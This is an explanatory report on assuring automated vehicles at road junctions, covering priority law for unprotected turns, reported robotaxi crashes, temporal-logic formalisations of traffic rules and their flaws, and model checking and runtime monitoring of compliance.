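# Assuring the safety of autonomous vehicles at road junctions: rule compliance and safe behaviour

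## Junctions, priority and what a safety claim says

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated limits. A junction, or "intersection" in American usage, is a place where roads meet or cross. Driverless taxis now pass through city junctions every day, and someone has to show or judge that they are safe there. This work draws on traffic law, software verification, vehicle engineering and crash statistics.

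Junctions need special attention because road users' paths cross there. Two vehicles can't occupy the same patch of road at once, so every junction needs some arrangement for who goes first. Priority, called "right of way" in American sources, is the legal relation that determines which road user must yield to which. Road users are in conflict when they will collide unless at least one changes course or speed.

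### Who yields to whom

British drivers follow the Highway Code, the official guide for England, Scotland and Wales. According to its *Introduction*, rules worded with MUST or MUST NOT are legal requirements, and breaking one is a criminal offence. Breaking a rule worded with "should" is not in itself against the law but can still affect a court case, as the charity Cycling UK explains in *Changes to the Highway Code*. American traffic law varies from state to state.

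At a signalled junction, lights let crossing streams of traffic through at different times. Under The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, a driver must stop at the white line unless the light is green. On amber, the driver may go on only if already over the line, or so close to it that stopping might cause a collision. On green, the driver may go on only if there is room to clear the junction safely, or to take up a position to turn right.

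Signs also assign priority, but without timing. At a Stop sign, a British driver must halt at the line and wait for a safe gap in traffic, one long enough to enter or cross without forcing a dangerous reaction. At a Give Way marking, the driver must yield to traffic on the main road but need not halt if the road is clear. Some American junctions have stop signs on all four approaches. At these junctions, according to the Washington State Department of Licensing's *Washington State Driver Guide*, the first vehicle to arrive goes first, a tie goes to the vehicle on the right, and a vehicle turning left yields to those going straight or turning right.

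At unmarked junctions, these duties depend heavily on the country. In Britain, the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* warns of junctions on side roads and country lanes "where nobody has priority". The state Department of Motor Vehicles' *California Driver's Handbook* gives the right of way to the first vehicle to arrive, or to the one on the right if two arrive together. When traffic lights fail, drivers treat the junction as unmarked in Britain and as an all-way stop in California.

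At a British roundabout, drivers give priority to traffic from the right unless signs, markings or lights direct otherwise. At an American one, traffic circulates in the opposite direction and drivers yield to vehicles already in the circle. Drivers also have a duty to pedestrians at every type of junction. British drivers turning into a road should give way to people crossing it or waiting to cross, and in Washington every intersection is legally a crosswalk, whether or not it is painted as one.

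### A turn across oncoming traffic

An unprotected turn crosses oncoming traffic without a signal phase that stops that traffic. It is a right turn in Britain and a left turn in the United States. In California, signal arrows show whether a turn is protected. According to the California DMV, a green arrow means a red light is stopping oncoming traffic, while a flashing yellow arrow permits the turn but requires the driver to yield. Many junctions have no arrow, only an ordinary green light for traffic in both directions.

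The turn requires five decisions: see, predict, wait, commit and clear.

Seeing means detecting everyone who could reach the crossing area in time to conflict with the turn, including cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians at the mouth of the road the vehicle is entering. Other turning vehicles make this harder. When two drivers in Britain face each other and both want to turn right, they can pass behind each other or in front. The Highway Code describes passing behind as generally safer, because a vehicle turning in front can hide traffic coming up beside it.

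Predicting means estimating where each of those road users will be over the next few seconds. Drivers' signals are weak evidence of what they will do, because a driver may have forgotten to cancel an indicator, and the Highway Code warns against taking flashed headlights as an invitation to proceed.

Traffic rules also govern where a vehicle may wait. In Britain, a driver turning right may enter a yellow box junction and wait in the middle if only oncoming traffic, or other vehicles waiting to turn right, block the way.

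Committing to a left turn means judging that the gap in oncoming traffic is long enough. Section 21801 of the California Vehicle Code requires a left-turning driver to yield to every oncoming vehicle close enough to be a hazard "at any time during the turning movement". The state's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 704. Left Turns (Veh. Code, § 21801)* (2025), defines a vehicle as a hazard if it is so near, or approaching so fast, that a reasonably careful person would realise there was a danger of collision. The turning driver must therefore still yield to such a vehicle if it is speeding. Washington's statute, as published by FindLaw, uses the narrower phrase "immediate hazard".

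Clearing the junction means getting out of the oncoming lanes and into the new road, and the duty to look continues throughout. California's courts have held that when a driver in the nearest oncoming lane stops and waves the turning driver across, the wave does not establish that the next lane is clear. If a pedestrian steps into the new road after the ADS has started to turn, the ADS must yield, and it may have to do so while stopped in the path of oncoming traffic. It therefore has to check the exit before it leaves its waiting place.

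In June 2022 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, crashed during an unprotected left turn. An oncoming car was approaching in the right-turn lane, which Cruise said reasonably indicated that it would turn right. The robotaxi braked hard partway through its turn to avoid a front-end collision and leave the other car a path, but the other car changed direction and the two collided. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072*, Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, though one incident is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The company disabled these turns across its fleet, then reintroduced them gradually after a software update.

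According to CarSifu's *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*, the other car was travelling at 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, and police found in a report that it was most at fault. The robotaxi may still have violated section 21801, because a turning driver must yield to an approaching car that is a hazard, and a speeding car can be one.

### Priority is owed by someone else

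The rules in the Highway Code "do not give you the right of way in ..."; they advise drivers when to give way to others. American courts work with the same idea. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2023), when one driver must let another go first, the driver with the right of way still "must use reasonable care to avoid an accident". The New Mexico Uniform Jury Instructions include an instruction titled *13-1205. Right-of-way not absolute*.

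An ADS that has priority may still be unable to proceed safely, because priority only places a duty on other road users. An oncoming driver who must yield to the ADS and ignores that duty will bear most of the blame. But the driver may not have noticed the ADS, may not know the rule, or may be unable to stop in time. Whether it is safe to proceed therefore depends on what the driver will actually do, and on what the ADS can still do if the driver fails to yield.

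Under Section 21801, a left-turning driver who has yielded and signalled may turn, and oncoming drivers must then yield to the turning vehicle. Priority therefore changes during the manoeuvre, but the change does not shorten the distance an oncoming car needs to stop.

In *Minnegren v. Nozar* (2016), which the Judicial Council of California cites, the court held that a driver who is already in the junction before another car approaches may assume that the other driver will obey the law and slow down. The California DMV's handbook, by contrast, tells drivers never to assume that others will give them the right of way. The two are compatible because the court was settling liability after a crash, while the handbook is meant to prevent one. But nobody can follow the handbook's advice completely, since a vehicle that did not rely at all on others stopping at red lights could never cross on green.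 An ADS has to rely on some assumptions about other people's compliance, and whoever argues that it is safe has to state them and say what happens when they fail.

### Compliant, safe, both or neither

Rule compliance means satisfying the applicable traffic rules, as interpreted and written down for checking. Safe behaviour keeps the risk of harm acceptably low, given what others may do and what the ADS cannot see. The two usually go together. For example, an ADS turning right at a British crossroads is both compliant and safe if it enters on green, waits in the middle until the last oncoming car has passed, checks that nobody is crossing the road it is turning into, and then turns with seconds to spare.

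A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017 is a plausible case of compliance without safety. The ADS of an Uber test vehicle, with two operators aboard, was driving straight ahead with priority. The light turned yellow as the Uber entered the junction, according to Insurance Journal's *Police Report on Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Tells Complex Tale* (2017). It was doing 38 mph, just under the limit. A Honda was turning left across three lanes from the opposite direction. Its driver said the first two lanes were backed up with cars and the third looked empty, in a statement quoted in Business Insider's article *Police*. The Honda hit the Uber, which rolled onto its side, but nobody was seriously injured. Police said the Uber had been obeying the law and cited the Honda's driver, according to Claims Journal's *Self-Driving Uber SUV Involved in Arizona Accident* (2017).

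The Uber had nonetheless passed a queue that could hide it from turning drivers, at close to full speed and as the light was changing. Slowing down would have given both the Uber and the turning driver more time to react. Whether failing to slow was unsafe or just unlucky depends on how much risk is acceptable. The prototype is long out of date, but current systems still encounter queues that hide them from turning drivers.

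A breach can also be harmless. Suppose an ADS reaches a Stop sign in open country, with a clear view for half a kilometre each way and nobody in sight. If it rolls over the line at walking pace, it breaks the law without endangering anyone. Sometimes a breach even lowers the risk. If an ADS is first in line at a red light and a van is coming up behind too fast to stop, moving a few metres over the white line may prevent a collision when the junction ahead is empty and in full view, although doing so is illegal in Britain.

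Suppose the ADS crosses the same line on red, this time to finish its turn before the oncoming queue sets off, and a cyclist at the front of the queue has to swerve. This is non-compliant and unsafe, even if nobody is hurt.

Crashes alone are a poor guide to which of these descriptions fits. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a collision in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, in which a car travelling at speed hit one of two robotaxis standing at a junction and pushed it into the other. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that the Waymo was stationary in 82 of the 186 Waymo crashes recorded in Los Angeles County by early October. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 serious crashes of driverless Waymos and finds that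 most came from other people's mistakes. When the Waymos did err, they were almost always too cautious, for example by stopping in a freeway lane, so standing still is not always safe.

One could object that the distinction between compliance and safety is empty, because traffic law already contains a general duty of care. In Britain, for example, people must drive with due care and attention. If every unsafe manoeuvre breaches that duty, no manoeuvre can be both compliant and unsafe.

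The objection has some force for a court looking back at a crash, but it is little help to someone checking an ADS in advance, because the general duty makes safety part of the rules without giving a method for deciding what is safe. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, observe that laws for drivers rely on vague terms such as reasonable care, which are hard to express formally. Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, wrote one of the Highway Code's junction rules as a logical formula in which "safe gap" is a true-or-false input that something else must supply. Checking the formula can confirm that the vehicle waited for whatever its software labelled a safe gap, but not that the label was right. The objection also does not address the harmless breach at the Stop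 sign.

### What the claim contains

Vehicle standards usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which means that some risk remains but society accepts it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) contrast this relative definition with the absolute one in everyday speech, where being safe means being in no danger at all. They argue that rules based on the absolute definition would put developers in an impossible position, because no one can foresee every situation on an open road and extreme caution makes a vehicle useless as transport. For example, an ADS that turned only when the oncoming road was completely empty would rarely hit anyone while turning, but it might never turn at a busy junction.

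The same review covers UN Regulation No. 157 and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which set approval requirements for automated vehicles. Neither defines safety or risk as such, but both treat risk as unreasonable when it is higher than that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. Judging the Tempe crash by that standard requires knowing whether a competent, careful driver would have slowed beside the queue, which the police finding that the Uber was obeying the law does not establish.

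A safety claim applies only within the system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, times and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. After its 2022 crash, Cruise reduced the area of its ODD and disabled unprotected left turns. Restrictions like these can make a claim easier to support, but the claim then covers less driving.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the unprotected turn, its central claim might be that a particular ADS, within a particular ODD, turns across oncoming traffic without unreasonable risk. Evidence of rule compliance supports part of that claim, namely that the ADS yields when the written rules require it to. It does not show what the ADS does when an oncoming driver is speeding, or when a line of stationary cars hides a motorcycle in the far lane.

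## Writing junction rules so that a machine can check them

Showing that an ADS obeys the rules at junctions means checking its driving over thousands of simulated and recorded turns. That is too many to check by eye, so researchers rewrite traffic rules as formulas. A runtime monitor, which is software that checks recorded or live driving against these formulas, can then flag each breach. The monitor's results depend on how well the formulas capture the law, and even a misplaced bracket can make it pass a dangerous turn or fail a careful one.

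### From a legal sentence to a formula

The first step is to choose the provision. For a right turn across oncoming traffic in Britain, the main one is rule 180 of The Highway Code, under which drivers wait for "a safe gap between you and any oncoming vehicle". Rule 170 adds duties to pedestrians, rule 174 covers waiting in a yellow box, and rule 176 covers the lights. The formal version should record that some of these rules use MUST and rule 180 does not. Provisions can also overlap. Alves and colleagues noticed that rules 175 and 176 both deal with traffic lights, and suggested combining them in a digital Highway Code.

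The next step is to name the actors and places. In Alves and colleagues' grammar, the automated vehicle is the only agent. Everything else is an object: a space such as a junction or lane, a moving object such as a cyclist, a fixed object such as a Stop sign, or an abstract object such as a safe gap. Actions connect the agent and objects. For example, "enter(vehicle, junction)" means that the vehicle enters the junction.

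A statement like this is a predicate, which is true or false at any given moment. Each predicate needs a definition that lets sensor data or recordings show whether it is true. "The vehicle has entered the junction" could mean that its front bumper has crossed the line, or that the whole vehicle has. Much of the legal interpretation lies in choosing these definitions, although the people who do this often don't describe it as interpretation.

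Then someone has to choose a logic. Ordinary logic has "and", "or", "not" and "implies", but no way to express order in time. Temporal logic adds operators for what holds at different moments. Its simplest common form, linear temporal logic, has four:

- **Always** p: p is true now and at every later moment. A red-light rule has this form: always, if the light is red, the vehicle does not cross the line.
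- **Eventually** p: p is true now or at some later moment.
- **Next** p: p is true at the next moment.
- p **until** q: q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every moment before that. If q is already true, p need never be true at all.

Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but not their duration. A rule such as "stand still for three seconds" needs an extension called metric temporal logic, which attaches a time interval to each operator.

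Finally, lawyers should check whether the predicates match the way courts read the provision, and engineers should check whether a vehicle can measure them. Both can test the formula by working through short sequences of events to see whether it gives the right result.

### Three Highway Code rules

Alves and colleagues formalised the first three of the Highway Code's fourteen junction rules. Rule 170 includes an instruction not to cross or join a road until there is a large enough gap. Their earlier version of it, with the symbols put into words, is:

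```
always (watch for road users until (nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap))
   implies eventually (enter the junction)
```

According to their explanation, the vehicle "may" enter at some time, but "eventually enter" in the formula means that the vehicle does enter. Linear temporal logic has no operator for permission, and the translation turned a permission into a requirement.

They changed the formula in a later paper, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*:

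```
always ((watching and nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap)
   implies ((there is a safe gap and nobody is crossing) until enter))
```

In this version, the gap must last until the vehicle enters. But "until" still requires the vehicle to enter eventually, at least under the standard definition. The formula also constrains other traffic, since the vehicle can't keep a gap open.

The earlier paper contains a third candidate. As an example of a property to verify, it states in plain English that the vehicle will not enter if a road user is crossing or there is no safe gap. As a formula, that is:

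```
always ((somebody is crossing or there is no safe gap) implies not enter)
```

The table applies all three to a single approach to a junction where no pedestrian is crossing. The verdicts follow from the standard definitions of the operators and are not Alves and colleagues' own.

| What happens | Rule 170 | Earlier formula | 2021 formula | Plain prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle enters in a safe gap | obeyed | pass | pass | pass |
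| There is never a safe gap, and the vehicle enters anyway | broken | pass | pass | fail |
| A gap opens and closes, and the vehicle waits for the next one | obeyed | pass | fail | pass |
| A gap stays open, but the vehicle does not move | obeyed | fail | fail | pass |

Both published formulas pass the only dangerous case, entering without a gap, because they apply only when a gap exists. The 2021 formula also fails a vehicle that lets a doubtful gap go by, as a careful driver does. The plain prohibition gives the same result as rule 170 in every case, but it would also pass a vehicle that never moved again. A developer who wants the vehicle to make progress therefore needs a separate requirement, and should not report a failure to meet it as a breach of rule 170.

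Rule 171 requires drivers to stop behind the line at a Stop sign and then wait for a safe gap. The 2021 paper's formula is:

```
there is a stop sign implies
   always (stop until (there is a safe gap and (there is a safe gap until enter)))
```

The problem is again "until". If a safe gap already exists when the vehicle arrives, and lasts until it enters, the vehicle can satisfy the formula without stopping. A harmless rolling stop in open country would therefore satisfy the formula but break the law. The formula also omits the white line, so it can't distinguish stopping behind the line from stopping beyond it.

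Rule 172 requires drivers to give way to traffic on the main road when they emerge across broken white lines. The published formula is:

```
always ((the vehicle is on a road and enters the junction)
   and ((there is a broken white line or a give-way sign) implies give way))
```

Read literally, this requires the vehicle to be entering the junction at every moment, so a vehicle that waited at the line would break the rule. That can't be the intention, because the explanation beside the formula begins "when" the vehicle enters. Moving the condition about entering to the left of "implies" would fix the formula. Alves and colleagues don't discuss this literal reading, and *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) reprinted the formula with the same brackets. The slip may have done no harm in the original simulation, where the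 vehicle followed separately written plans, but a runtime monitor using this formula would flag every vehicle that stopped to give way.

These problems are no reason to reject temporal logic itself. Anyone can test a formula against four short scenarios and find the fault in an afternoon, whereas an English sentence can stay ambiguous for decades. But someone has to do the testing, and a formula that looks precise may discourage people from trying.

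### The missing definition of a safe gap

Even a correct formula for rule 170 relies on something else to determine whether "there is a safe gap" is true or false. In Alves and colleagues' simulation, a random generator supplied this value, which is reasonable for testing whether a program follows a rule when given the facts.

Alves and colleagues also used the same input, "safe gap", for any situation in which the vehicle needs to take extra care, including crossing a box junction and waiting in a lane to turn, to keep the language simple. But a gap in oncoming traffic depends on how fast the vehicles are approaching, while the space beyond a box junction depends mainly on whether the queue ahead has moved. A single flag doesn't show which of these judgements went wrong.

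Other vague terms raise the same problem. Rule 170 begins by telling drivers to take extra care, which no sensor measures. The Highway Code also leaves out time limits that a machine needs. The 2021 paper includes limits on how long the vehicle spends watching, waiting and entering, but according to the paper these do not come from any highway code. Such choices may be sensible, but they are the modeller's own, so a reviewer should be able to see them listed separately from the law.

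Two other approaches make different parts of the rules explicit, one helping engineers more with geometry and the other helping lawyers more with review. Schwammberger and Alves used a spatial logic, which describes how stretches of road lie next to one another. It replaces the unexplained flag with a measurable definition of a safe gap, free space at least as long as the car. This definition omits speed, so a five-metre space is long enough for a four-metre car even if a lorry is about to fill it. A separate check looks for overlap between the car's planned path and the space that others occupy or have claimed. A later paper, *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022), leaves the required size open because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) focuses on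 readability. It presents rules 170 to 183 in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into the programming language Prolog and run. A lawyer can read the rules without learning any symbols, and "can" explicitly means "has permission to", which avoids the mistake in the first version of rule 170. But Logical English does not make vague terms precise. Sartor and colleagues note that phrases such as "take extra care" may need additional common-sense rules, and they assume that the vehicle's sensor readings are correct.

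### German rules in measurable terms

In 2022, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, went further towards rules that a computer can apply to recorded traffic. They extracted rules from the German traffic regulations, made them concrete, defined the predicates, and wrote the formulas in metric temporal logic. They also used court decisions, a legal commentary and feedback from lawyers, and listed the main legal sources beside each rule so that readers can trace a formula back to the law.

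They also expressed priority as numbers. Each sign gives a vehicle a number for turning left, going straight and turning right, and the vehicle with the higher number has priority. On a priority road, for example, going straight scores 5 and turning left scores 4. A Give Way sign scores 2 in every direction and a Stop sign scores 1. A road without a priority sign scores 3.

Their rule for turning left is the German version of the unprotected turn. "Ego" is the vehicle under test. For an oncoming vehicle that is going straight, the rule is:

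```
always ((ego is turning left, the other vehicle is oncoming and going straight,
         and ego does not have priority over it)
   implies (always (ego does not endanger the other vehicle)
            or ego is not in the intersection))
```

A second branch applies the same condition to an oncoming vehicle that is turning right into the same road. The condition is that ego does not have priority, which is weaker than requiring the other vehicle to have it. This matters at a junction without signs, where the left-turning vehicle must give way even though both vehicles score 3 and neither has priority by number.

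"Does not endanger" could have been another undefined flag, but Maierhofer and colleagues defined it using the conflict area, which is the part of the intersection where the two vehicles' lanes overlap. Ego must meet two conditions:

- While ego is in the conflict area, it does not cause the other vehicle to brake, and the other vehicle does not enter the area within the next 1.0 second.
- While the other vehicle is in the conflict area, ego does not enter it within the next 0.5 seconds.

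"Causes to brake" is defined as true if ego is no more than 15 metres ahead of the other vehicle, measured along that vehicle's path, and the other vehicle is slowing by at least 1 m/s². A computer can evaluate all of this from recorded positions, speeds and accelerations.

The researchers chose these numbers, which they call user-defined parameters, and the choice affects which vehicles pass the check. Suppose an oncoming car is 40 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h when ego turns across its path. Its driver brakes at 4 m/s², and ego clears the conflict area two seconds later. The car is then still about 20 metres away, outside the 15-metre limit, so ego passes the check even though it made the other driver brake firmly. In the same paper's traffic-light rule, a vehicle never has to brake harder than 4 m/s² to stop for a yellow light. The definition can also wrongly count a driver as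 forced to brake by ego, for example when an oncoming driver slows gently within 15 metres of ego only to make a turn.

These errors are easier to deal with than an undefined "safe gap" because anyone can see the 15-metre limit, dispute it and change it. The Stop-sign rule is equally explicit. Before passing the stop line, a vehicle must have stood still for 3 seconds with the line no more than 1 metre ahead, where standing still means moving at no more than 0.1 m/s. A rolling stop fails this rule, though it could satisfy the formula for Highway Code rule 171. However, rule 171 itself sets no minimum time, so a British version could not present the 3 seconds as a legal requirement.

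The formalisation has wide gaps, which Maierhofer and colleagues list. It leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, congestion and waiting within an intersection, and it assumes that ego has an unobstructed view. An unprotected turn in a city often involves several of the omitted conditions at once. For example, the vehicle may be waiting in the middle of the intersection while a queue blocks its view and someone crosses the road it is about to enter. Passing the left-turn rule is therefore evidence of little more than how ego treats oncoming vehicles that it can see.

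### Matching laws to scenes with a language model

Writing rules by hand is slow, and every country has its own. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, used a large language model to work out which laws apply in which traffic scenes. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each covering a single scenario. They also listed 227 tags for scene features, such as a T-intersection, and labelled each provision by hand with the tags that apply.

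The model then had to reproduce those labels. For each pair of provision and tag, it predicted, yes or no, whether the provision describes a scenario with that feature. The researchers trained a short prompt for each tag rather than retraining the model. This prompt is added to the question and helps the model separate that tag from similar ones. The researchers tested the method on provisions held back from this training.

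The method reached an F1 score of 0.804, compared with 0.513 for the best alternative tested. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's tags that are right, with recall, the share of the right tags that the model finds. Most of the gain was in precision, which rose from 0.397 to 0.763. Recall rose from 0.925 to 0.953.

The remaining errors matter because the system retrieves a provision only if the scene has every one of that provision's tags. A missing tag makes the system retrieve the provision in too many scenes, which may restrict the vehicle needlessly. A wrong extra tag can make the system miss a provision that applies. For example, if the model attaches "crosswalk" to a provision about yielding to oncoming traffic, the system will not retrieve the duty to yield at a junction without a crosswalk. When Jian and colleagues used the model without the learned prompts, it often made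 this type of mistake, attaching "intersection" or "crosswalk" to provisions that merely mentioned traffic lights.

With a precision of 0.763, roughly one in four assigned tags is wrong. An average doesn't show which provisions the wrong tags belong to, and losing a parking rule is much less serious than losing the duty to yield when turning left. Someone assuring an ADS would need the errors for each safety-critical provision.

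The model then turns the retrieved provisions into instructions about what the vehicle must and must not do. These scored 0.733 and 0.772 for word overlap with instructions written by people, about twice the scores of the best alternatives. However, word overlap is a weak test of legal meaning, because changing the single word "oncoming" to "following" would change the whole duty.

The method is more useful for drafting tags and instructions for people to check than for making decisions. People can check all 310 provisions, since the researchers labelled them all by hand. The researchers also ran the system as a live monitor in a field test with 20 automated vehicles, but a monitor can't flag a breach of a provision that it failed to retrieve. Automation would save the most effort where rules are numerous or change often, but people would have to check its output as quickly as the rules change.

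### When the rule changes

A correct formula can become wrong when the rule it formalises changes. In the version of rule 170 that Alves and colleagues formalised in June 2021, drivers turning into a road should watch out for pedestrians crossing it and give way to those who had started to cross. Since 29 January 2022, the rule has been that drivers should give way to pedestrians "crossing or waiting to cross" either the road the driver is leaving or the one the driver is entering. *Updates*, the Highway Code's official change log, records the revision along with a new rule H2 on giving way to pedestrians.

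The older formulas have a predicate for a road user who is crossing, but none for one who is waiting to cross. If an ADS turns in front of someone standing at the kerb, "somebody is crossing" is false, so the turn satisfies even the plain prohibition. A monitor using these formulas would check the turn against the law as it stood in 2021.

The hard part of adding "waiting" to the formula is defining it, because a person at the kerb may be about to cross, looking at a phone or expecting a taxi. Schwammberger and Alves's logic does not model pavements. It represents a pedestrian as a fixed point that appears on the road when the person wishes to cross, so something outside the logic has to detect that wish.

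The machine-checkable rule also needs to record the legal force of the duty. Cycling UK points out that none of the main 2022 changes it describes introduced a new MUST rule. The duty to give way to people waiting is a "should". A monitor should therefore report failures to give way to them, but not classify every one as a crime.

When a driver is turning right, the timing of the duty to give way also matters. Shortly before the revision took effect, a reader asked on a government blog what would happen to a driver turning right from a yellow box who had to wait for a pedestrian. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (2022), which runs Britain's driving tests, replied that whether it is safe to give way to people waiting to cross depends on the circumstances. A formula for this duty should apply when the vehicle commits to the turn, while it can still wait safely, and not once it is in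 the oncoming lanes.

Formal rules therefore need version control, the software practice of keeping every version with its date and the reason for the change. The record for each formula should include the exact legal wording, where it applies, the dates it was in force, whether it is a MUST or a "should", and the definitions and numbers behind its predicates. In the 2022 revision, the cyclists' rule about turning moved from rule 72 to rule 74, and rule 72 became a rule about road positioning, so a turning formula labelled only "rule 72" would now point to the wrong text.

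Some changes affect only one country or one predicate. In September 2023 the default speed limit in built-up areas of Wales fell from 30 to 20 mph, and rules 113 and 124 of the Code changed to match. In October 2025 the sign for a route reserved for buses and cycles stopped needing a plate with the word "only". The second change might not require a new formula for reserved lanes, but it could still cause errors if the software that reads signs relies on the plate.

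Old versions of the rules have to remain available, because a monitor reviewing a drive from 28 January 2022 should apply the rules of that day. If an ADS passed its pedestrian checks under the 2021 wording, that result does not carry over to the current rule, so someone has to repeat the checks with people waiting at the kerb.

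## Checking a vehicle against the written rules

Once the junction rules are written as formulas, engineers can check an ADS against them in three main ways. Model checking examines every situation that a model of the decision software can reach. Runtime monitoring applies the formulas to actual driving. Violation search runs the ADS in simulated traffic and keeps altering the scene to try to make the ADS break a rule.

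| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | The decision logic, a model of its surroundings, and the rules | A proof, or a sequence of steps that leads to a breach | The logic cannot break the rule in any situation that the model contains |
| Runtime monitoring | Positions and speeds from a drive, a map, signal states, and the rules | A verdict on each rule, with the time of any breach | The drive contained no breach that the data could reveal |
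| Violation search | The driving software, a simulator, and the rules | Scenes in which the ADS broke a rule | The search found no breach in the time allowed |

With any method, a failure leaves someone with a breach to examine or a faulty formula to fix, but what a pass means can differ greatly between methods.

### Model checking the decision logic

A model checker is a program that works out every state a system can reach and tests whether a property holds in each one. If the property holds in every state, the checker has proved that the system satisfies it. If the property fails, the checker produces a counterexample that engineers can follow step by step to the fault.

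In their 2021 study, Alves and colleagues used model checking at two levels on software that follows Highway Code rules 170 to 172. At the design level, they modelled the vehicle, the junction, a traffic sign, a road user and a safe gap each as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks attached. They checked 18 properties of this design with the tool UPPAAL. At the development level, they wrote the vehicle's decision-making as a program and checked 12 properties with AJPF, a tool that explores the program's possible runs. The design and the program satisfied all 30 properties.

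Some of the design properties are basic, such as that the model never gets stuck. Four concern timing. One of these, for example, requires the vehicle to watch for road users for at least two time units before it enters the junction. The researchers chose the time limits themselves, so these checks confirm only that the model keeps to them. The property closest to a traffic rule is that the vehicle never enters while a road user is crossing. The researchers checked this with one, two and three road users. It is a plain prohibition, so the faults in their "until" formulas do not affect it.

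None of the 18 design properties requires the vehicle to stay out of the junction when there is no safe gap. That requirement appears only at the program level, where AJPF confirmed that the vehicle enters only when it "believes" there is a safe gap. A belief is whatever the program has stored as a fact, and it may be wrong.

Alves and colleagues list the limits of their own work:

- The software has no driving behaviour, so they did not verify the vehicle's speed or trajectory.
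- They did not model collision avoidance.
- They modelled only one automated vehicle.
- They checked the design and the program separately, so no proof covers the two together.
- The junction is a small grid, because model checking becomes impractical as the grid grows. The list gives its size as 9 by 9, but the description of the program shows nine squares, three by three.

The study therefore proves compliance with a few rules but doesn't show whether the vehicle would avoid collisions. A vehicle with this logic could wait for everyone to cross, enter a gap it has stored as safe, and drive into the side of a car while still satisfying all 30 properties.

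Alves and colleagues classify all 12 program-level properties as safety properties, but "safety" has a technical meaning here. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) explains that in formal methods, a safety specification is any requirement that some undesired thing never happens. "Always stay in lane" is a safety specification in this sense, even though changing lanes is often safe. Anyone who cites a count of verified safety properties in a safety case should therefore list the properties too.

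Formal checking can also find faults in larger programs. In *A Systematic Framework to Identify Violations of Scenario-dependent Driving Rules*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2021) extracted the rule-related logic from the source code of Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving platforms. They used an automatic solver to look for conflicts with 28 rules on crosswalks, traffic lights, stop signs and intersections. They found 19 violations, seven of which could create a severe risk of hitting a pedestrian or blocking traffic. This is stronger evidence of the method's usefulness than 30 passes on a small grid, because the faults were real and the code was not written for the study.

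A proof can also cover collisions if the model includes motion. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) designs separate driving policies for open roads, merging and crossing a junction, based on each vehicle's ability to brake and accelerate. It proves that a whole journey is safe if the policy for each situation is safe and the transitions between situations meet certain conditions. But the proof assumes that a separate module has solved perception and that nearby road users obey the traffic rules, so it doesn't cover an oncoming driver who runs a red light.

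### Monitoring actual driving

A runtime monitor needs only a record of road users' positions and speeds, not access to a vehicle's software, so it can also check human drivers. Maierhofer and colleagues applied their German rules to recordings of human drivers at two junctions controlled by signs. Almost all vehicles obeyed the priority rule and gave way to oncoming traffic when turning left. About 90% satisfied the Stop-sign rule. Most of the rest rolled slowly through, and some stopped on the line or just past it.

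The 90% figure makes drivers look more compliant than they were. The formula applies only when a vehicle passes a Stop sign, so the vehicles that never met one, which were most of those recorded, satisfied it automatically. If 30% of the vehicles had met a Stop sign, for example, an overall failure rate of 10% would mean that a third of the drivers who had to stop failed to do so properly. The left-turn result has the same weakness, because a driver going straight ahead can't break a rule about turning left. A monitor's report should therefore give the number of encounters in which each rule applied and the share in which the vehicle broke it.

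Maierhofer and colleagues also ran the monitor on simulated junctions with traffic lights, where about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. They built further scenes by hand, some with deliberate breaches, because recordings may not contain every situation the rules cover. Deliberate breaches are a sensible test of any monitor, since one that misses known breaches can't be used to show that a drive followed the rules.

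Jian and colleagues used their monitor on automated vehicles at a national driving competition in China. Twenty systems from research institutions drove on real roads among virtual traffic. The monitor, a computer in the boot of each vehicle, received the movements of the vehicle and of the virtual road users, and checked them against the rules. The researchers designed 15 scenarios to induce violations, drawing on real urban situations in which human drivers often break the law. The scenarios combined road markings with background vehicles that started moving when triggered.

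More than half of the 20 systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority. These included emergency vehicles, pedestrians at marked crossings, and oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, which is the conflict in an unprotected turn. Seventeen systems (85%) illegally crossed lane markings, such as double yellow lines or, when changing lanes, a solid white line. Experts reviewed the monitor's results and found them accurate.

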